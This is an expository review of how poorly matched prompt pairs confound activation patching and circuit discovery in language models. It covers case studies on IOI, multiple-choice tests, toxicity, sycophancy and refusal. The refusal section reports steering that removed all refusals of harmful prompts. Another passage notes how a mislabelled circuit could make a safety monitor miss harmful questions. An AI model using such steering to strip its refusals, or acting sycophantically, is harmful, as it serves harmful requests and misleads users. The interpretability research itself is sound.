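Brain imaging researchers met a related problem decades ago. In *cognitive subtraction*, they scanned people during two tasks, only one of which involved a particular mental process, and attributed the difference between the scans to that process. This relies on *pure insertion*, the assumption that adding a process leaves all the others unchanged. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) disputes the assumption with an experiment on naming objects. Retrieving a word's sound did not by itself activate the inferotemporal region, but it strongly changed that region's response to recognising an object. Subtraction would have missed the region's part in naming, which the experiment detected with a factorial design that varied each process separately and in combination.

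The same arithmetic applies to prompts. In a hypothetical example, a researcher studying why a chat model refuses harmful requests measures the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

| | Command | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.0 |

If all the clean prompts are harmful commands and all the counterfactuals are harmless questions, the measured effect is 4.0. Harmfulness contributes 3.0 of this (its effect among questions), the command form contributes 0.5 (its effect among harmless requests), and the remaining 0.5 arises only when the two occur together. Harmfulness has no single effect, because its effect is 3.5 among commands and 3.0 among questions. With only two of the four combinations in the dataset, researchers can measure the total of 4.0 but can't separate it into these parts.

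The choice of prompts also affects the interactions inside the model that make noising and denoising disagree. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compares how the two methods rank the attention heads of GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rankings correlated at 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 with counterfactuals that swapped the names and 0.509 with ABC prompts. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with ABC prompts fell to 0.15.

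A mathematical bound in the same paper helps explain the pattern. The interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the signals that bypass the component, and how sharply the rest of the model curves. An extra difference between the prompts generally moves the bypassing signals further, so it can disturb the score of a component that responds only to the target variable. This is another reason to keep the prompts close, although the bound only limits the size of the interaction and does not predict it.

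### Prompts collected from natural text

Some researchers compare groups of existing prompts instead of writing pairs. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) look for circuits of features, which are interpretable directions in a model's activations. One of their toxicity datasets consists of web prompts with toxicity scores either above 0.85 or below 0.10. They score a connection between two features by taking the share of toxic prompts on which both are active and subtracting the same share for benign prompts.

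Ordinary confounding returns here because nobody assigned toxicity to these texts. Whatever led someone to write an insult also influenced the topic, the spelling and the length. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, give the example of angry reviews, which tend to use profane language. The reviewer's anger is a confounder, as age was in the smoking study. A connection that responds to swearing would score highly on the web prompts even if it did not respond to polite cruelty. Such a swearing detector may be useful to Saadatinia and colleagues, who want to steer the model away from toxic output, but it would be a mistake to call it the model's toxicity circuit.

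Patching between the two sets would not solve this. It would measure the effect of each swap exactly, but the swaps would still tend to remove swearing. The researcher has to measure the nuisance variables and compare prompts that match on them, which is possible only if both sets contain such prompts.

Many datasets fall between written pairs and separate sets. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studies how models grade text. It pairs items from existing datasets, such as Yelp reviews, that deserve different ratings, and matches each pair on token length. The clean prompt has the higher rating in half the pairs, and the counterfactual has it in the other half. This cancels any difference that goes with being the clean prompt, but not one that goes with the rating. If favourable reviews mostly mention the food and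 unfavourable ones mostly mention the waiting time, that contrast remains whichever prompt is the clean one.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of how models represent concepts, uses pairs of passages written by language models on the same topic and in the same register, only one of which contains the concept. It kept a pair only if all the contributing models agreed about the concept. Writing the passages in pairs controls topic far better than searching through reviews, but the models' agreement is only about the target variable, so it is no evidence that the passages match in other ways.

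### A working list of nuisance variables

These variables are worth checking in almost any prompt dataset.

| Nuisance variable | Example of how it enters a pair |
|---|---|
| Length and position | "The Eiffel Tower is in" is a word longer than "The Louvre is in", so the last word comes later. |
| Token identity and frequency | Changing "John" to "Naomi" removes a repetition and also introduces a rarer name. |
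| Format | The clean prompts end with "Answer:" and the counterfactual prompts end with a full stop. |
| Prior probability of the answer | "Paris" is a likelier word than "Lilongwe" after almost any text, whichever capital the prompt asks for. |
| Topic | The true statements are about geography and the false ones are about medicine. |
| Difficulty | "12 + 5" needs no carrying, but "47 + 38" does. |

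Differences in format are easy to overlook. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds contrasting word lists to steer models, includes style mismatch among the failures it describes. If the two lists differ in surface form, the resulting vector encodes the format.

Difficulty is even harder to see, because two questions can look alike even if the model gets one right far more often than the other. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues analyse the easy and hard parts of a school science test separately. Llama-3.1 8B got 93 per cent of the easy questions and 79 per cent of the hard ones right, while the smaller Gemma-2 2B got 79 and 59 per cent. If the clean prompts came from the easy part and the counterfactuals from the hard part, the circuit could include components that respond to the model's uncertainty.

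### Moderators and steps in the mechanism

A variable on this list is a confound only if it differs systematically between clean and counterfactual prompts and affects the measured result. If it is the same within each pair but changes the size of the effect, it is a *moderator*. Length was a moderator in the previous section's example, where an edge mattered more on short prompts than on long ones. It would have been a confound if the clean prompts had also been longer than their counterfactuals.

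In a study by Feldhus and colleagues, answer format was a moderator. They asked models to judge the same texts either on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a label such as yes or no, and traced a separate circuit for each format. For grammar judgements in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the label circuit. Format was constant within each pair, so it confounded neither circuit. But a researcher who used only the rating format and called the result "the grammar judgement circuit" would include nine heads that the model uses only for ratings.

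Matching within pairs does not deal with a moderator. The researcher must either vary it across pairs or limit the claim to the value used. According to Fong and Grimmer, 97 per cent of the survey experiments in their review used a single text for each condition, so each experiment's results apply only to the wording it used unless the effect is the same for other wordings. A circuit found with only one template has the same limitation.

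The third possibility is that the variable is a step in the mechanism. Matching on it then removes part of what the researcher is looking for, a mistake that epidemiologists call *overmatching*. Someone who matched smokers to non-smokers on the amount of tar in their lungs would conclude that smoking does little harm. In IOI, a researcher might consider repeated words a nuisance and decide that both prompts should contain one, so the counterfactual could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This pair is legitimate, and Heimersheim and Nanda list it as a way to trace the value and position of the indirect object. However, a component that detects only that some name occurs twice would score zero on it. To find that component, they recommend a counterfactual that breaks the repetition.

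Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that are consequences of the treatment. They regard a hostile tone as part of what makes an advertisement negative, so removing it would change the treatment being studied. A useful test for prompts is whether a writer could change the variable without changing the target. If the target is repetition of a name, the name's frequency is a nuisance variable, because a writer can replace a common name with a rare one and keep the repetition. Removing every repeated name would remove the target itself. Whether difficulty is a nuisance depends on the claim. Carrying is a nuisance in a study of how the model tells addition from subtraction, but it is part of the mechanism in a study of how the model adds.

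Overmatching is especially likely if the researcher matches prompts on a text embedding (a vector that summarises a text) or on the model's own activations. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) gives the example of product reviews. An embedding of a whole review records the product, which the researcher may want to match on, but also words such as "loved" and "hated", which define the treatment. Positive and negative reviews then lie far apart and have no good matches. Neubrander and colleagues prove that if a classifier can tell from the embedding which group a text belongs to with only 1 per cent error, at most 10 per cent of texts have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9, which leaves few comparable texts.

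Choosing prompt pairs with similar activations pushes EAP scores towards zero, whatever the component does. *AutoLexSteer* guards against a milder version of this problem by rejecting words that are too close in meaning. For example, it excludes the pair "belief" and "trust", whose similarity of 0.86 exceeds its limit of 0.7, because there is too little contrast between them.

Neubrander and colleagues recommend hiding the words that define the treatment before computing the embedding. They advise against erasing everything that predicts the treatment, since confounders predict it too. A circuit researcher who matches natural prompts could likewise hide the words that carry the target variable. This idea comes from statistics and still needs testing in circuit research.

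### Does the contrast define the task?

One can object that a prompt pair has no confounds. Mueller and colleagues write that "The counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent". They explain that if the counterfactual for IOI replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than just producing the indirect object. On this view, a pair that changes both harmfulness and sentence form defines a task that involves both, and the resulting circuit is correct for that task. A researcher who wants to study only one of them would need a different pair.

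The objection is right that each score measures the effect of a particular change, but the researcher can still give the circuit the wrong name. Suppose the researcher who compared harmful commands with harmless questions publishes a "harm detection circuit". Other people will take the name to mean that the circuit responds to harmful questions and not to harmless commands, and they may build a monitor on it. Any heads in it that detect only the command form will miss the harmful questions and respond to the harmless commands, although every patching score was correct. "The circuit that separates harmful commands from harmless questions" would have been an accurate name, but few people want to know about that circuit. Fong and Grimmer make the same point about surveys. They note that one can always redefine the treatment to include whatever came with it, but the treatment is then much more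 loosely connected to the theory that the experiment was supposed to test.

Whether a variable is a confound depends on the researcher's claim about the circuit as well as on the prompts. If the clean prompts are longer than the counterfactual prompts, length is a confound for the claim that the circuit processes grammar, but it is the target variable for the claim that the circuit counts tokens.

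## Where have poorly matched prompts changed the circuit that was found?

Several researchers have kept the task and the model fixed, changed only the contrasting prompts, and found different components. In one case, only 4 of a circuit's 30 edges remained after the researchers swapped the contrast set. It is usually harder to establish why the result changed, because the new prompts differ from the old ones in several ways at once. Each case below is therefore given one of three grades. In a *shown confound*, an experiment traces the changed result to a particular nuisance difference. In a *shown sensitivity*, the result changes with the contrast, but the cause remains open. A *warning* is based on an argument about the design of the prompts.

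### Noise against replaced words

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a counterfactual that needs no second prompt. They took a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", added large random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and restored clean activations to see which ones brought back "Paris". They concluded that models recall facts mainly in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, while processing the subject's last token. The noised prompt has the same length, format and other words as the original, but no real text produces the noised vectors.

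In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting prompts with noise and with replaced words on GPT-2 XL. They used 145 pairs of true statements with equal token counts and different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With replaced words, that peak hardly stood out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as with replaced words.

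One possible reason is that replacing the tower's name with the temple's preserves what the two share, such as being a famous building. Noise destroys that shared information as well as the information about the city, so restoring an MLP that carries the shared information has a larger effect under noise.

Zhang and Nanda show that the peak depends on how the prompt is corrupted, but they do not claim that the peak under noise is an illusion. Noise also does not always give the sharper peak. When they patched MLPs in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, replacing the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Restoring a window of layers together also contributed to the original result, since restoring one layer at a time in GPT-2 XL gave a weak peak or none with either method.

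Their IOI experiments show how noise can affect which attention heads are detected. In 500 prompts, they either added noise to the second mention of the subject or replaced it with the other name, which changed "John gave a drink to" to "Mary gave a drink to". They then restored one head at a time and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In another experiment, they left the second mention unchanged and replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones. The table lists the heads they detected using logit difference. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

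| Change to the clean prompt | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" gets noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" become random names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

By this measure, noise and replacement differ by one head, 3.0. The gap widens with other metrics. When Zhang and Nanda measured probability instead, noise made head 0.10 appear to hurt the task, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. On clean prompts, this head attends from the second "John" to the first. Noise largely removed this attention, probably because a head in the first layer reads the noised vector directly.

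The disruption from noise spread to later layers. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave "Mary" an average of 58 per cent of their attention. With a replaced name, they kept this pattern but attended to the other name. With noise, they split their attention, giving "Mary" 26 per cent and "John" 21 per cent. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally direct the Name Movers' attention, recovered all of the logit difference after a replacement but only 49 per cent of it after noise.

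Noise therefore did more than remove the information about which name repeats. This is the closest case here to a demonstrated confound. The nuisance difference is that the noised vectors resemble no real word, and head 0.10 had the wrong sign only with noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. They recommend replacing words where possible and using noise only when no similar word of the same token length exists.

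Results differed more in the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda either replaced "45" with "01" or added noise to it. Using logit difference as the metric, they found five heads with replacement and eight with noise, with three in common. Earlier studies using more elaborate methods had already found four of the five heads from replacement, and only two of those four were also found with noise. This too shows that the choice between replacement and noise affects which heads are found, and agreement with the earlier studies favours replacement. But those studies used the same "01" contrast, so a head that merely reacts to the token "01" could appear in all of them.

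### Which word changes

The first and third rows of the table both use ordinary names, but they differ more than the first and second. Replacing the second "John" found three S-Inhibition Heads and only one of the three Name Movers. Replacing the two names in the first clause found all three Name Movers and no S-Inhibition Heads. Adding noise to those two names and measuring logit difference found the same five heads as replacing them.

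The direction of the patch is a likely explanation. Zhang and Nanda used denoising, which restores activations in the counterfactual run. If that run reads "When Gary and Nora went to the store, John gave a drink to", a restored S-Inhibition Head can redirect attention, but the prompt has no "Mary" for a Name Mover to copy. A restored Name Mover has an effect by itself because its output already carries "Mary". In the other contrast, both names are still present, so redirecting attention is enough to change the answer.

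These results show that the circuit found depends on the contrast used. Calling this a confound would be misleading, because each contrast measures a real effect, though for a different estimand. A researcher who publishes only the third row as "the IOI circuit" would leave out the heads that signal which name to avoid. Zhang and Nanda advise trying several choices of token when the task allows it.

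The contrast between prompts also limits which heads some metrics can detect. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the right answer, so restoring them should lower its probability. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, the probability of the right answer, "Mary", fell to 0.0005 and could hardly go lower, so a search based on probability found neither head. When they swapped only the second name, the probability was 0.03 and the search found one of the heads. When they used noise instead, it was 0.13 and the search found both. Logit difference has no such floor, and searches based on it found both heads in all three cases.

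### Name order in IOI

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, averaged over ABBA and BABA prompts. Miller and colleagues scored the two orders separately and found the higher faithfulness on BABA prompts mentioned earlier. As in the original test, they replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over ABC prompts, separately for each token position.

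Name order is a moderator here, since both groups of prompts have the same ABC contrast. The pooled average of 87 per cent could come from 87 on both orders, or from 77 on one and 97 on the other. In the second case, the circuit would be missing something that matters mostly for one order. The S-Inhibition Heads transmit the position where the repeated name first appeared, which differs between ABBA and BABA. A component that handles position is therefore a reasonable candidate for what is missing, though the comparison does not test this.

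The number of ABC prompts averaged also affected the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven per template. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more, and was lower when they used values from individual ABC prompts instead of averages. Researchers comparing two circuits therefore need to use the same kind and number of contrast prompts for both.

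Miller and colleagues showed that the faithfulness score is sensitive to prompt order by testing a fixed circuit on both ABBA and BABA prompts. They did not search for a new circuit on each order, but they suggest that Wang and colleagues might have included different edges if they had measured faithfulness differently. Running the search separately on ABBA and BABA prompts would show whether the edges change too.

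### Labels and questions in multiple-choice prompts

To answer a multiple-choice prompt, a model has to work out which option is right and then output that option's label. A contrast between prompts can change either step, and the resulting circuits may have little in common.

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues includes ARC, a school science test. One ARC question is how a tiger gets its stripes, and the correct option is "from its parents", labelled D. MIB provides four kinds of counterfactual for such questions, and all of them change the format.

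| Change | Right label afterwards | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the options | B | Question, labels, set of options |
| Use numbers as labels | 4 | Question, options and their order |
| Use random letters as labels | E | Question, options and their order |
| Shuffle and use random letters | H | Question, set of options |

Mueller and colleagues left out changes of meaning because ARC questions have no common template in which to swap one word for another. The question is the same in both prompts and comes before the options. Attention heads cannot use later tokens, so every component produces the same output at the question's tokens in both prompts, and any edge that works only at those tokens scores zero. These pairs therefore cannot show whether the model recalls, while processing the question, that stripes are inherited.

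Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, object to this design. They look for circuits that explain a model's answer to one particular question, and they argue that changing the labels mostly yields edges that match labels to options, rather than edges that retrieve facts or relate the question to the options. This is a warning based on how the prompts are built, not on a comparison of two circuits. The argument works well for their example, a change from letters to numbers, but less well for shuffled options. When the correct option moves from fourth place to second, any component that signals the chosen option's position changes its output, so the contrast does capture part of how the model chooses.

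Wu and Barez keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" This brings in the components that read the question, but it also changes other features of the prompt, including its length. One of the questions they print, about two girls pulling on a rope, has 40 words, and the replacement has six. EAP-IG, which they use, needs prompts of equal length, so the shorter one has to be lengthened, for instance with padding. An edge that responds to the length of the question could then get a high score.

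Removing the question does not always remove the behaviour either. For three marketing questions, Wu and Barez give the probability that a small Llama model assigned to the right option, minus the average probability for the wrong ones. The differences were −0.04, 0.17 and 0.96 with the question, and −0.16, 0.39 and 0.53 without it. On the second question, the model favoured the right option more strongly when the question was missing. They give position bias, a tendency to favour certain places in the list, as one reason the model can still prefer an option without the question. Three examples are too few to show how common this is, but on a question like the second, the edges that carry the question's influence push the model away from the right answer.

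#### Changes in difficulty

Format changes can also make a question harder. Mueller and colleagues measured accuracy on the easier half of ARC for each kind of counterfactual. Shuffling the options barely changed accuracy, but unfamiliar labels sometimes lowered it.

| Model | Original | Numbers as labels | Random letters as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 79% | 78% | 57% |
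| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 73% | 66% | 26% |

With four options, 26 per cent is about chance, so a random-letter pair for Qwen compares a question that the model usually gets right with one on which it does about as well as guessing. These figures show that the model's behaviour is sensitive to the format. Whether the extra difficulty also changes its circuit is an open question, though components that react to a strange format could easily appear in it.

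A simpler task in the same benchmark has a less obvious difference. Its prompts state a colour and then ask for it, as in "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" Replacing the noun or the colour can turn this true statement into a false one, such as "A banana is pink" or "Salmon meat is yellow". Llama-3.1 8B answered 70 to 72 per cent correctly on the three kinds of counterfactual that usually make the statement false, and 90 to 98 per cent on the original and the six kinds that keep it true. The public test set has only 50 questions, but the gap is large. Gemma and Qwen scored at least 92 per cent on the false statements. For Llama at least, a contrast meant to change only a noun also makes the prompt contradict what the model has learned about the colour of the thing named.

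The benchmark's metric also can't measure the effect of changing only the noun or the colour. It subtracts the logit of one prompt's right answer from the logit of the other's. The right label is D in both prompts, so the result is zero whatever the circuit does. Anyone who uses this metric on labels has to change the position or the label of the right answer, even to study how the model chooses that answer.

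#### Swapping labels and contents separately

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated the two jobs more directly. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on ARC and on a version of the colour task that refers only to "this object", which avoids any conflict with stored facts. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's activations, to identify the winning option from the residual stream, either just after the last option or in the text "Answer: (" that precedes the model's reply.

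Wong and colleagues then shuffled the labels but left the option texts in place. After the last option, the probes still predicted the position of the winning text, but not its new label. Near the point of reply, they predicted the new label but not the position. The researchers conclude that the models first select an option by its content and only later attach the label.

If that is right, a counterfactual that changes only the labels mainly reveals the second stage, as Wu and Barez suspected. The patching results differed between the models. Wong and colleagues moved the correct content to a different label, then copied the activation at the end of each affected option from the clean prompt into the counterfactual. They copied it either to the option with the same content or to the option with the same label. For Llama, matching by content restored 70 per cent of the answer's logit and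 matching by label restored 18 per cent. For Qwen, matching by label restored more, 91 per cent compared with 71 per cent for content.

They also copied only the direction that their probe used to detect a correct option. Matching by label now restored 75 per cent in Llama and 38 per cent in Qwen, while matching by content restored nothing in either model. The activation at the end of an option therefore seems to mix information about the content with a smaller signal tied to the label, in proportions that vary between models.

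These experiments support the warning about label changes but do not confirm it, because Wong and colleagues patched whole residual stream states and did not search for circuits of edges. A researcher could settle this by running one discovery method on the same questions with changed labels, shuffled options and changed questions in turn, then comparing the edges.

### Contrasts from unrelated text

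CircuitSteer, a steering method by Saadatinia and colleagues, provides the most direct test of a contrast set. Its circuit consists of the 30 feature-to-feature connections that appear more often on target prompts than on contrast prompts by the widest margin. The method then averages the directions of the circuit's features and uses this average to push the model away from the behaviour.

In experiments on the model Gemma-2-2B, Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts fixed and replaced only the contrast prompts. They did this for toxic web text and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. The sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice survey questions in which a fictional person first states a view. As a baseline, they redrew both targets and contrasts at random from the original data. The shared-edge counts in the table are calculated from the overlaps they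 report and the fixed circuit size. "Reduction" is how much steering lowered the average toxicity score or the probability of the sycophantic answer.

| Contrast set | Toxicity: shared edges | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: shared edges | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 of 30 | 0.167 | 30 of 30 | 0.070 |
| New draw from the same source | 27 | 0.191 | 10 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia articles | 16 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.000 |
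| General web text | 4 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Targets and contrasts both redrawn | about 18 | 0.175 | about 11 | 0.073 |

With unrelated text as the contrast, the sycophancy circuit shared no edges with the original and steering had no effect. Saadatinia and colleagues blame the missing multiple-choice format, and the arithmetic of the score shows how this could happen. Suppose a connection that responds to lists of options is active on 95 per cent of the sycophancy prompts, and one that responds to the user's opinion is active on 60 per cent. In Wikipedia articles they are active 1 and 10 per cent of the time. The scores are then 0.94 and 0.50, and if there are 30 connections of the first kind they fill the whole circuit. Had the contrasts been multiple-choice questions too, the first connection would have scored about zero. (These percentages are invented.)

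The experiment does not isolate format, however, because Wikipedia articles also differ from survey questions in topic, length and style, and none of them contains a user with an opinion. The new draw from the same source presumably had the right format, yet it shared only 10 edges with the original and reduced sycophancy by 0.014. Elsewhere in their paper, Saadatinia and colleagues treat any reduction below 0.02 as noise. By that standard, a contrast set of the right format also failed, so something other than format must matter. The experiment shows that the discovered circuit is sensitive to the choice of contrast set, but format is only a plausible, unproven explanation. One further contrast set of multiple-choice questions on unrelated topics, and another of the same survey topics written as ordinary prose, would help to separate the causes.

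The result for toxicity was different. With general web text as the contrast, only 4 of the 30 edges remained, but steering still achieved about 70 per cent of the original reduction. Averaging over many features probably explains this, because two circuits can differ in most of their edges and still point in a similar direction. A researcher may take successful steering as proof that the circuit is right, but here two nearly separate sets of edges would both have passed that test.

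### How much change is ordinary?

Some of these differences are close to the variation from randomly redrawing the same kind of prompt. For toxicity, a random redraw left about 18 shared edges and Wikipedia contrasts left 16, so the loss with Wikipedia is barely distinguishable from that of an ordinary redraw. The loss with general web text is clearly larger. For sycophancy, a random redraw left about 11 shared edges and the new contrast draw left 10, so the new draw stands out for its weak steering rather than its overlap.

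Circuits found from single prompts vary even more. Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from a single IOI prompt, five from other IOI prompts, and one averaged over 1,000 prompts. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven. Without a baseline like this, a report that a new contrast changed half the edges means little. The studies of noise and of multiple-choice labels give no such baseline for the heads or edges they discuss, which is another reason to grade most of them cautiously.

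### Topic in a refusal experiment

Researchers who study why chat models refuse harmful requests often compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, but the two sets differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses. Saadatinia and colleagues tried to remove the topic difference by running each harmful prompt both alone and after a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that led the model to comply. They recorded activations at the first token of the reply, where the model commits to refusing or answering.

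Steering with the resulting circuit cut refusals by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 89 per cent to zero on 100 test prompts. Saadatinia and colleagues compared this with a common method that adds the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts at a single layer. With that method, at the same nominal strength, the refusal rate was 92 per cent. They conclude that the common method had mostly captured the content of the prompts and not the decision to refuse.

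That may well be true, but the two methods also differed in the number of layers, the token position and the use of features instead of raw activations, so the result is only a warning about topic. The new pairs also have a mismatch, since only one prompt in each pair contains the instruction to comply. A feature that detects such an instruction would separate the two sets perfectly. Adding a neutral system prompt of similar length to the other prompt would remove the difference in length and format, but the two prompts would still differ in what they tell the model to do.

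## How should the prompt pairs be constructed?

A flaw in the rule that generates the pairs can recur throughout a dataset of thousands and go unnoticed, because nobody reads every pair. Stuart splits a matched study into a design stage and an analysis stage. In the design stage, researchers define similarity, match units and check the matches. Only then do they start the analysis. The procedure below applies that split to prompts.

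1. Name the target variable in words that a stranger could use to sort prompts, such as "the subject's name occurs twice".
2. List the nuisance variables, leaving out any that are steps in the mechanism.
3. Choose the estimand: which clean prompts, which replacement values and which direction of patching.
4. Build the pairs by editing a template, or match prompts collected from natural text.
5. Validate every pair automatically, and read a random sample.
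6. Fix the prompts, filters and metric before computing any patching scores.

Circuit researchers routinely build prompt pairs by editing, and some validate the pairs automatically. The other steps come mostly from statistics, and there is little evidence yet on how much they improve the resulting circuits.

For step 2, Stuart recommends a generous list of variables, because leaving out an important confounder can cause serious bias, whereas including an irrelevant variable adds only a little variance. If the list is too long to handle, variables likely to affect the outcome take priority. In a patching experiment, the prior probability of the answer would therefore rank above the topic of an introductory clause.

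### Minimal edits

A minimal edit changes as few tokens as possible while still changing the target variable. The two prompts then match exactly on every variable that depends only on the unchanged tokens, including variables the researcher never thought of. Statisticians call this exact matching. Exactly matched pairs are rare in existing data, but a template can generate thousands of them.

The edited words can still differ in other ways, so the replacements should come from a restricted list. To replace "John", a researcher could use only men's names that are one token long and about as common as "John". Psycholinguists have long built word lists this way, for example by matching concrete and abstract nouns on length and frequency before comparing how quickly people read them. As the number of variables to match grew, Anne Cutler asked in a 1981 paper whether psycholinguists would still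 be able to run any experiments in 1990.

Prompt length has to be counted in tokens, and the count depends on the model, so a dataset that is well matched for one model may be useless for another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on the greater-than task, whose prompts end with the first two digits of a year. GPT-2 small completed every prompt correctly, but Llama-3-8B completed none correctly. Llama's tokenizer splits a year into three digits and then one, so the model had presumably never seen one two-digit token follow another.

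CircuitKIT, the software library by Seth and colleagues, has three settings for pairs whose prompts differ in token length. It can drop the pairs, add neutral tokens to the counterfactual prompt, or leave the pairs alone. Dropping is the usual default, although it can change the population of prompts. Padding keeps the pair but gives one prompt tokens that the other lacks. If the word list is long enough, choosing a different replacement word with the right number of tokens avoids both problems.

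### Counterbalancing

Some differences cannot be removed from a pair. For example, if the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John", the answer tokens have to differ. *Counterbalancing* makes such a difference occur equally often in each direction across the dataset. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, each name would be the right answer as often as the wrong one, and the names would appear in the order ABBA in half the prompts and BABA in the other half.

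Suppose an edge raises the logit of "Mary" by 0.3 on clean prompts, regardless of who received the drink. In a counterbalanced dataset, it adds 0.3 to the logit difference when "Mary" is correct and subtracts 0.3 when "Mary" is wrong, so its average score is zero. Without counterbalancing, the edge could be included in the circuit as part of the mechanism for finding the indirect object.

Averaging scores across prompts can hide an edge that helps on ABBA prompts and hurts equally on BABA prompts, so the researcher should store the scores separately for each combination of name order and answer.

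### Several counterfactuals for one prompt

One clean prompt can have several partners, each changing a different variable. Haklay and colleagues used Winobias, a gender-bias benchmark with sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". The model then has to complete "The pronoun she refers to the". The right answer is "doctor", but the stereotypical one is "nurse". Two edits, made separately and then together, give three counterfactuals. The last column shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on each kind of prompt.

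| Prompt | Right answer | Stereotype favours | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | doctor | nurse | 34.5% |
| "She" becomes "he" | doctor | doctor | 79.2% |
| Doctor and nurse change places | nurse | nurse | 81.6% |
| Both edits | nurse | doctor | 51.9% |

Changing only the pronoun keeps the right answer but removes the conflict with the stereotype, so a component that uses sentence structure to identify who gave the apples would score zero on this pair. Making both edits changes the right answer but keeps the conflict, so a component that responds only to the conflict would score zero. Comparing the circuits from the three counterfactuals could help separate the effects of grammar from those of the stereotype.

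Haklay and colleagues patched with average activations over 16 prompts of all four kinds instead of using any of these pairs, because each pair would reveal only part of the mechanism. They expected the average to recover more of the circuit, but it cannot show which parts of the circuit respond to the stereotype.

### Holding one factor fixed at a time

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) paired each prompt with several others to find out what information a component carries. They call the prompt that supplies the replacement activation the *donor*. In one example, given the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first. Replacing the first MLP's output at the last token with its output from the donor "Cologne Carnival can be found in" drops "Yahoo" to 95th. But the donor differs in both subject and relation (location instead of ownership), so the example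 cannot show which of them the MLP was carrying.

Guo and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of donor. One kind shared the relation with the original prompt, another shared the subject, and the third shared neither. A donor that shared both would state the same fact, so these three complete a two-by-two factorial design. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. Only 47 subjects appeared in at least three relations, which gave 150 prompts and 141 pairs of each kind. The effect of a swap was

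$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference before the swap and $Y_{\text{swap}}$ the logit difference after it. Squaring counts changes in both directions, and zero means that the swap had no effect.

| Donor | First MLP (layer 0) | Attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
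| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | little changed |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |

When the paired prompts shared a relation, most of the effect of swapping the first MLP disappeared. When they shared a subject, most of the effect of swapping the late attention layer disappeared. Guo and colleagues conclude that, at the last token, the first MLP carries mainly the relation and the late attention layer mainly information about the subject. The finding about the attention layer agrees with earlier work on how models retrieve facts.

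Changing the relation in these prompts also changes the wording, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the MLP as sensitive to the relation or template. The first MLP receives only the token at its own position and what one attention layer has added, so much of its effect may come from the last word of the prompt, such as "by" or "in". Donor prompts that express the same relation but end in a different word would test this.

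Differences in how closely the donors matched could also have affected the results. Guo and colleagues chose donors whose logit differences were similar to the original prompt's, but same-subject pairs were less closely matched than same-relation pairs, by a factor of 1.63. They take this as evidence that the MLP result is not an artefact of matching. It does support the attention result, where the looser same-subject pairs had the lowest score. But the MLP's lowest score came from the tighter same-relation pairs, so the imbalance could have contributed to it, though probably not by much. When they varied the closeness of the donors in a larger set, from the nearest neighbour to a random prompt, the MLP's score moved between 0.124 and 0.189 without a steady trend.

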